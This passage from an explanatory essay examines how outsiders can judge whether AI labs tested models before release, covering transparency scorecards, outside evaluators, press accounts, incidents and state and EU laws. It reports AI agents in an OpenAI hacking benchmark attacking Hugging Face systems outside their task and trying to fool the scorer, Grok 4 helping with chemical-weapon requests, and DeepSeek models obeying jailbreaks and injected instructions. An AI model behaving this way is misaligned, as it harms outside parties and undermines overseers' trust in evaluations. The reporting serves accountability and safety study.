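Leaving a lab out avoids guessing about its practices, but it can mislead people who look only at the ranking. Cohere is last with 8%, while Mistral, which broke its promise to publish a framework, doesn't appear. The omission also raises the industry median, which would have been 13.5% instead of 18% if SaferAI had given each of the six signatories 0%.

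Either choice can be defended, depending on what the score is meant to measure. Zero is a fair score for these labs' public commitments in a framework, since they had no framework. As a score for how they manage risk, zero would repeat the problem with xAI's zero in 2024. A ranking could avoid both problems by listing such labs separately under "no framework published".

### An index that measures disclosure

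Missing information is easier to score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, because the index measures what companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses adequately, so a missing point means the company disclosed too little about that item or nothing at all.

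In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gets a point for naming the program that collects web pages for its training data and explaining how site owners can opt out. It gets 0 on the item about usage data in training because it did not disclose enough to meet the index's criteria. Readers can't tell from that score whether Anthropic trained on such data, or how much.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) assessed one flagship model from each of 13 companies, including xAI's Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3. The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The assessed models are all old now, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same companies have documented their 2026 models.

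Even a high total may not reveal much about a company's safety tests. The index covers data, labor and computing power as well as the model and its use. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the wages paid to data workers as an example of an item. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" items, which cover what goes into building a model. A company could score well on those without mentioning biological weapons. Someone interested in dangerous capability evaluations would do better to look up the items on risk and ignore the total.

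#### Information from the companies

The index has changed how it collects information, and this affects its scores. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and ten companies averaged 37. For the second, six months later, they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts that had not been public, and 14 companies averaged 58 on the same 100 items.

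At least part of this rise probably came from asking companies for answers, since a company that knew an answer but had never had a reason to publish it could now earn the point by replying. This is a real improvement for a transparency index, because the new information became public. In an assessment of safety practice, the same rise would make it look as if 14 companies had become much more careful within half a year.

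Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports that year: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The index team wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored above average as a group. Writing a report creates new disclosures, but companies that already disclose a lot may also be more willing to write one, so the comparison doesn't show how much writing the reports raised scores.

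Meta submitted a report but still scored only 31, down from 60 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents this as a significant decrease in transparency, but also notes that 2025 was the first edition to revise the original items. The set of companies also changed, so some of the fall in the average from 58 to 40 may come from harder questions and different companies, as with FLI's changing panel and indicators.

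### Judging practice and published claims

AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, is closer to FLI's index. It describes what AI companies should do and uses public information to score seven of them (Stein-Perlman, 2025). One category covers sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 35% in that category, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, while Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 0%.

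A separate score for sharing makes it easier to see when a company does badly on disclosure but better elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, scored low on sharing but had the highest planning score, 26%. The planning category covers whether companies plan for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon and for safety to be difficult.

The separation is incomplete, though, because the planning score is also based on public information. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek each scored 0% for planning, which means Stein-Perlman found nothing public that earned credit. Companies can easily keep plans private, and may have good reasons to if the plans concern security or competitors, so OpenAI's zero is only weak evidence that no one there had made a plan.

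In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no good way to play them down. The same seems true of most scorecards. People repeat the scores, even though the notes behind them are often more useful.

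Scorecards can rank the same companies differently because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta had made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google had left itself more discretion. Other scorecards also give credit for safety research and model cards. A buyer might therefore choose Meta for its firmer promises or Google for its greater public evidence of safety work.

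On his other site, AI Safety Claims, Stein-Perlman examines whether labs' published evaluations support their conclusions. Suppose a lab reports that its model beats human experts at virology questions and concludes that the model is safe to release. To support that conclusion, the lab also needs something like evidence that its safeguards work or an argument that answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. If the report leaves this out, it doesn't support the lab's claim, even if the staff have a good unpublished argument.

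This kind of check shows when a long report describes weak tests, whereas an index of disclosure can easily reward such a report. But the check only works if the lab has published a report. Counting only the flaws found would therefore favor labs that publish nothing, since they have made no argument to criticize, which is the opposite of the bias in FLI's index.

### Checking promises against public evidence

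Some researchers judge companies by what governments asked them to do, or what the companies agreed to do. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies' published safety policies with 42 practices recommended by the British government. The highest score was 82%, far above any of SaferAI's ratings, because the centre used a different list and a more lenient standard.

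Google DeepMind, which scored 75%, lost points on capability scaling, the practice of tightening safeguards as models improve, because it was still preparing its policy. Google later published that policy. Anthropic lost points on controlling and auditing training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. It may well have had practices that it didn't think to describe. Both deductions were correct based on what the companies had written in 2023.

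Public evidence is enough to check whether a company kept a promise to publish. Mistral's silence shows that it did not keep its promise of a safety framework, because nothing it did in private could have fulfilled that promise. But a company can test its models in private, so missing documents don't show that it broke a promise to test, such as the red-teaming promise in the White House commitments. If a study finds no documents and gives a company zero for both public reports and red-teaming, only the zero for reports is a finding about what the company did, since the zero for red-teaming reflects a lack of evidence.

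Readers cannot tell missing documentation from missing testing by an overall compliance score alone. A company that ran every promised test but published nothing could get the same total as one that neither tested nor published. Scores for each commitment are more informative, as long as the researchers mark which commitments a company could have met in private.

The table compares what each scorecard measures and what readers can conclude about a lab from a low score. A low score on any of these scorecards doesn't show that the lab ran no tests.

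| Scorecard | What it measures | How it treats silence | Private information used | What a low score allows one to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2024 edition | Risk management, judged from all public documents | Low or zero rating | None | The lab had published little evidence of managing risk |
| SaferAI, 2025 ratings | Commitments in a safety framework | 0% for any criterion the framework does not mention; no score for labs without a framework | None | The framework promises little or is vague |
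| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about a company and its flagship model | No point | Companies can submit new information, which the index makes public | The company disclosed little |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practice and information sharing | Little or no credit | None | Few good practices were publicly visible |
| AI Safety Claims | Whether published evaluations support a lab's conclusions | No argument to assess | None | The published argument is weak |
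| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023 | Published policies against 42 recommended practices | Lost points | None | The policy left out recommended practices |
| FLI AI Safety Index | Practice and disclosure in six domains | Each reviewer decides | Survey answers from five of nine companies | Reviewers saw little credible evidence of good practice |

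## What outside testers, staff and journalists can reveal about testing

Apart from a few survey answers, the scorecards are based on what labs publish, so they can't show whether a lab that published nothing about testing tested its model. Sometimes other people know, such as outside evaluators who tested the model before its release, or employees who ran the tests or saw a manager cancel them. Occasionally a test goes so badly wrong that the lab has to talk about it. Most of these people have signed agreements that limit what they may disclose, and the lab usually has a lot of influence over the terms.

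### Evaluators with access before release

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, do much of the outside testing of unreleased models, along with a handful of private organisations. Among these, METR studies what models can do by themselves, Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, SecureBio covers biological risks, and the security firm Irregular tests hacking. If one of these testers says it tested a model before release, that is strong evidence that some testing took place, because it doesn't depend on the lab's word.

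A missing outside report is much weaker evidence about testing than a published one. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". All twelve partnership reports are about models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the absence of a Google or Meta model is very little evidence that those companies skipped testing. METR also says xAI has given it access and free usage, but the list has no report on any version of Grok. METR may have used that access only for research, or it may have run tests that nobody published.

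An evaluator may also decide not to test a model even when the lab cooperates. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, OpenAI said that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. METR had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

The "Partnership" label doesn't show when a test took place. METR's report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI launched the model. METR is clearer about some recent models, describing its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as "predeployment". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots success rates on hacking tasks against each model's release date. This helps readers follow progress across the industry, but the institute could have tested any given model before or after its release.

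Even an evaluator's own staff may not know about a test. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the organisation gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation may generate or see the model's output. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they make anyone else less likely to hear of a test the lab decides not to mention.

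### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI gave the fullest answers when FLI asked labs about their terms for outside testers. Evaluators can freely publish tests they run on the released model. A non-disclosure agreement covers their pre-release results, and they need OpenAI's approval before they can publish them. OpenAI also has the final say on what its system cards report. METR has published a report under these terms and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review.

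OpenAI also said that some evaluators prefer not to share their full findings with the public, and gave certain tests by CAISI and the AI Security Institute as examples. So capable government teams have run tests whose full results are not public. OpenAI names both bodies in its system card for GPT-5.5, so readers at least know that they tested that model. If a lab had the same arrangement but published no card, outsiders could not distinguish it from a lab that nobody had tested.

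For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google publishes its own high-level summaries of outside evaluators' findings and decides what goes into the model card. It doesn't log their prompts or the model's replies, which protects the evaluators' methods but may leave the evaluator with the only complete record of a test.

The survey also found that OpenAI gave at least some evaluators a helpful-only version of its model, while Google turned off the filters relevant to each evaluator's subject. Two labs reported that the longest continuous access they gave any evaluator was more than two weeks, but neither selected the option for more than three. Labs also capped evaluators' queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers. An outside test mentioned in a safety report may therefore have been quite short, even at a lab that takes such testing seriously.

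Outside testers may also have financial ties to the labs whose models they test. OpenAI listed METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it, but did not list Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular that way. Google pays evaluators for their time and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. METR takes no payment but accepts free use of models.

An evaluator that needs a lab's cooperation for its next project has a reason to be gentle, whoever pays for the work. Still, METR (2026) publicly criticized Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research in May, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

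Outside evaluators sometimes learn about more than their own tests. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what public readers were missing.

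Access of this kind is fairly new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the organisation's early work with labs as pilots, with no formal arrangements or commitments on access. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part in an assessment of the AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects.

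### Tests of the released model

Once a model is public, anyone can test it and publish the results without the lab's permission. When a lab hasn't published a safety report, these results are often the first evidence to appear, and they are easy to misread.

The post *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) describes tests on 10 and 11 July 2025, just after the model's launch. An independent tester asked for help with several harmful topics, including chemical weapons, illegal drugs and extremist propaganda. Grok 4 complied, often after its visible reasoning had identified the request as dangerous. The tester deliberately avoided sophisticated attacks and concluded that little meaningful red-teaming seemed to have taken place before release.

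The post is convincing evidence that Grok 4's safeguards were weak that week, although it gives individual examples and no success rates, and the tester did not try malicious code or advanced biological weapons. It is much weaker evidence about what testing xAI did. A comment under the post explains that xAI had filters meant to catch these requests, but they worked poorly. xAI may never have checked them, may have seen the poor results and launched anyway, or may have checked a version of the model with different instructions.

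Weak safeguards are even less informative about xAI's dangerous capability evaluations, because xAI ran those with the safeguards removed. On 15 July the tester noticed that xAI had added simple filters for some subjects, but found that they did not help. xAI could have added them in response to the criticism, whether or not it had run its own tests.

The likelihood ratio measures roughly how much weak safeguards should change the estimated probability that a lab ran safety tests. As an invented example, suppose safeguards are weak in 30% of models whose labs tested and 60% of models whose labs did not. The ratio is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5, which lowers a prior of 80% that the lab tested to 67%. If the safeguards are strong, the ratio is 0.70/0.40, or 1.75, which raises the same prior to about 88%. The true ratio for weak safeguards is unlikely to be near zero, because labs that publish detailed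 test results also release models that people manage to misuse.

CAISI has done similar work on a larger scale. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, twelve times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

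CAISI ran the same tests on DeepSeek's models and their rivals, so its results are much more informative than a collection of examples. CAISI is part of an American government department and was judging a Chinese competitor, so some readers may suspect bias. They can repeat the tests on the same models because DeepSeek releases its weights.

DeepSeek also illustrates why weak safeguards do not imply a lack of testing, since its own evaluation of R1 from the same month had found the same weakness to jailbreaks.

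Outsiders can also measure dangerous capabilities that a lab has never reported on. METR's list includes three reports on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, all produced without company involvement. Such reports give the public some of the information a missing safety report should have contained, but they don't show whether the lab had that information at launch.

### Accounts from staff and the press

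Employees may know firsthand whether anyone ran the evaluations before launch, but in the best-known cases they have described testing that was rushed rather than skipped.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams.

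OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's safety report, called a system card, until August, almost three months after the launch. Before then, someone who knew only that the report was missing might have wondered whether OpenAI had tested the model at all. But the Post had already reported that OpenAI tested it, and that some staff thought the process was inadequate.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods. METR, one of the outside testers, wrote in its report on o3 that it had done the work in a relatively short time. This statement is a useful check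 on the newspaper's account because METR was named as the source, while the newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous.

One complaint in the Financial Times was that labs often test an earlier version of a model than the one they release. In 2026, Google told FLI that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. The model card summary did not mention them. If the changes were as small as Google says, the test results should still apply, but readers of the card had no way of knowing that the model had changed.

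#### What staff risk by talking

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whichever side is right, employees who believe Balesni will be less willing to tell an evaluator that the company skipped a test.

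Contracts can also keep people quiet. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned, and it dropped the practice after this became public in May 2024. The company told FLI in 2026 that it has no such clauses except where a current or former employee has entered a mutual agreement. It added that its confidentiality clauses could still affect some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports inside the company or to regulators.

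Meta answered that none of its agreements contain clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. FLI still criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

An employee who can report an untested model to a regulator may therefore still be unable to tell a newspaper about it, so the absence of leaks from a lab is weak evidence that it ran its tests. That evidence is weaker still for labs that get little press attention. Reporters have spent years cultivating sources at OpenAI and probably have far fewer at Mistral or Z.ai.

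### Incidents that expose a test

The public sometimes hears about a test because it went wrong. In 2026, Google and Meta confirmed mishaps during tests run by Irregular, an outside tester. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing accident, so such a confirmation is good evidence that an outsider was testing its models.

How much the confirmation adds depends on what the company had already disclosed. In its answers to FLI's survey, Meta named Irregular as the firm that had carried out cybersecurity evaluations, so that relationship was public by July 2026. Google told FLI that outsiders had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for cyber and other risks, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as examples, but not Irregular. The confirmation therefore told outsiders more about Google than about Meta. In its survey answers, neither company identified the test that went wrong.

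In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when hundreds of the AI agents taking part attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those systems had nothing to do with the agents' assigned tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Nobody would have expected a safety report on that model, so without the attack the public might never have learned of the test.

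The investigation also revealed the date of a test, which safety reports rarely include. OpenAI started the ExploitGym runs on 7 and 8 July, just before the general release of GPT-5.6, using models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs may not have affected the decision to release the model. They also show that a test can be run and still have doubtful value, since many of the agents spent their time looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

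#### METR's access to OpenAI's records

After the attack, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine some of its internal records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a fuller set. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. With so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

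OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its infrastructure, and its own investigation and planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the official start as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later.

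OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to thirty in the public version. The researchers stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text.

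METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with the labs and worried that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. In the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one critic blamed OpenAI for the "extremely restrictive terms" and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes.

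The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

Someone with this kind of access could find out whether and when a lab had run a particular evaluation, because the lab's systems keep records of individual runs. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to explain an attack, not to check which safety tests the company had completed before releasing its models.

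### Evaluators inside the labs

An evaluator who works permanently inside a lab could do that checking. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host such evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model in training, talk to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, which include promises to test.

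Within a week of the pledges, more than 100 researchers and others had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, disclose the nature of their access, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the lab. Large firms may find the last condition hard to meet. Accenture, a consultancy Anthropic chose as an evaluator, expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, and Anthropic expects to invest the same amount.

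#### Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

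These terms are considerably better than those OpenAI set for the July investigation. They are also better than what Anthropic seems to have wanted at first, since Reuters reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. By November, METR had published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

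#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Under Apollo Research's agreement, for example, six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models could covertly work against the company, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

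The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the company had skipped a biology evaluation before a launch, and OpenAI declined to attest to this, Apollo would need other proof to publish the claim. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

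Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scope of OpenAI's new AI safety programme. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

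METR's part of the programme may be the most useful for finding gaps in OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

None of these projects checks whether OpenAI completed its dangerous capability evaluations before a release. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards for models in training and internal use. SecureBio's review at Anthropic comes closer to such a check because it examines what the company has written about biological and chemical weapons.

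### How well each source separates tested from untested labs

The table ranks the sources by how much they could change an estimate that a silent lab tested its model before release.

| Rank | Source | Can it show that the lab tested? | Can it show that the lab did not? | Who controls what becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluators or investigators with access to internal records | Yes, often with dates | Yes, if the records are complete and the question is within their scope | The lab sets the scope and can redact; the terms vary widely |
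| 2 | Evaluators who tested the model before release | Yes, for their own tests | No | Often the lab; governments may also keep findings private |
| 3 | Staff and press accounts | Yes, if the source was close to the tests | Yes, but outsiders can seldom confirm it | Staff and journalists, within the limits of staff contracts |
| 4 | Incidents during tests | Yes, for the test that went wrong | No | Mostly the lab, unless a victim or evaluator speaks first |
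| 5 | Tests of the released model | Hardly | Hardly | The tester |

The order of the second and third rows is debatable. Only staff can readily say that a test never happened, and if a named member of the testing team said so and provided documents, that would be better evidence than most evaluators can offer. Staff accounts rank lower here because the sources are usually anonymous, may know only part of the company's work, and have more often described a rushed test than a missing one.

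Incidents rank below both because nobody can go looking for them. A lab that tests carefully may never have one, so a lack of incidents is almost no evidence of whether it tested.

The better sources also mostly cover labs that already publish a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic have embedded evaluators, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have not reported any outside tests before release. For labs like those three, outsiders may have only tests of the released model, the source at the bottom of the table.

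## What laws, regulators and auditors can obtain

Outside evaluators, even those who work inside a lab, see only what the lab agrees to show them. But governments can require a lab to publish its results or report them to officials in confidence, and they can obtain its records through a subpoena or an audit. Only required publication reliably informs the public, so a lab that has published nothing may still have tested thoroughly and reported the results in confidence.

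### Duties to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The fuller duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

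A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Such an incident could happen, for example, because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

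Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law has no exception for previews, so Google's 2025 argument that an "experimental" model doesn't need a model card yet would be hard to make in California now. A model that only the lab's own staff use needs no public report.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies to a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI did this in 2025 with Grok Code Fast 1, before SB 53 took effect. The day before the law took effect, xAI issued a new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which cites the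 law's definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act will add a very similar duty. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended, final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds and requires the same summaries. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also give a new state office a statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts. These statements won't cover tests, but they will give New York a list of the labs that owe a report.

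#### What silence means when it may be unlawful

A large lab can still publish nothing about a test without breaking either law. The model may fall below the computing threshold, which outsiders can seldom check because labs rarely publish how much computing they used. The change from the previous model may be too small to count as substantial. Most importantly, the lab has to summarize only the assessments it conducted under a framework it writes itself. If that framework omits manipulation, the lab can lawfully publish nothing about manipulation testing, whether or not it did any.

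If the framework does promise a test, silence about it is much more informative, because the law gives labs that ran the test a better reason to publish than labs that skipped it. A lab that ran the test but left it out has broken the duty to publish, and it can fix this by publishing. A lab that skipped the test has broken its framework, and it cannot report on the test without admitting this or making a false statement, which is another violation.

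Of the invented Lab B's 91 models without a report, it had tested 72, or 79%, and had not tested the other 19. If the law led it to publish reports for 90% of its 80 tested models, and nothing else changed, only 8 tested models would lack a report, alongside the 19 untested ones. A missing report would then lower the estimated probability that it had tested a model from 80% to 30%. If it published reports for only 50%, 40 tested models would lack one, and the estimate would be 68%. How much the law changes what readers can infer from a missing report depends on whether labs obey it, and a penalty this small may not persuade all of them.

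SB 53 also makes it easier to distinguish a withheld result from one that doesn't exist. A lab may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. A lab that withholds a dangerous virology result under this rule should therefore leave a visible note that it removed something.

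SpaceXAI published its card for Grok 4.5 six days after releasing the model, a gap that would have been unremarkable in 2025. But the card was late under California law if Grok 4.5 exceeded the computing threshold and SpaceXAI had not published the required summaries elsewhere by launch.

Labs may challenge duties like these in court. xAI has sued over AB2013, a separate California law that requires summaries of training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the company objects to forced speech and the disclosure of trade secrets. Both objections could also apply to summaries of safety tests.

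#### Alleged breaches

The best-known allegations under SB 53 concern OpenAI, which publishes more about its tests than most labs. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model with high cyber capabilities from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

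OpenAI had run tests and described them, so this dispute was about the quality of the tests and what they obliged the company to do. The Midas Project's later complaint is closer to the question of missing tests. According to Forlini, by September the group had counted at least three violations in 2026, including OpenAI's failure to assign risk tiers to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI maintains that it complies. But it promised those tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it introduced as a document focused on its legal obligations in California and the EU, so it is hard to see why the promises in it would be optional.

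The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when asked about the February allegation. The state sued OpenAI in November, but that suit concerns the company's handling of dangerous tests and was brought under laws other than SB 53. So far, SB 53 has led to new frameworks and given critics more material, but no penalty under it has been publicly reported.

### Duties to report in private

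Both state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses. New York has the same three-month default, but the new office has to agree to any other schedule. Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. California will publish yearly reports on serious safety incidents from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. The information in them will be anonymous and aggregated, so nobody will be able to use it to judge a particular lab.

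#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

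A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts such a model on the market. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if it has acted in good faith and provides an interim report. In the Model Report, the lab explains why it considers the risks acceptable and documents its evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. It must also include any reports from independent outside evaluators, or justify not having used any.

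An official with that file can see which tests the lab ran and which it did not. The public may see nothing, because signatories have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of dangerous capability evaluations for Mistral Large 3. If that model counts as having systemic risk, Mistral had to send the AI Office a report on its evaluations, and officials there may already know whether it ran them.

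The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from a provider, and fine one that refuses or gives misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger threat to a large lab than California's $1 million. But the law protects confidential information in the Commission's requests and the answers to them, and the Code does not require the AI Office to list the Model Reports it has received, so an outsider has to ask a silent lab whether it has filed one.

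#### China

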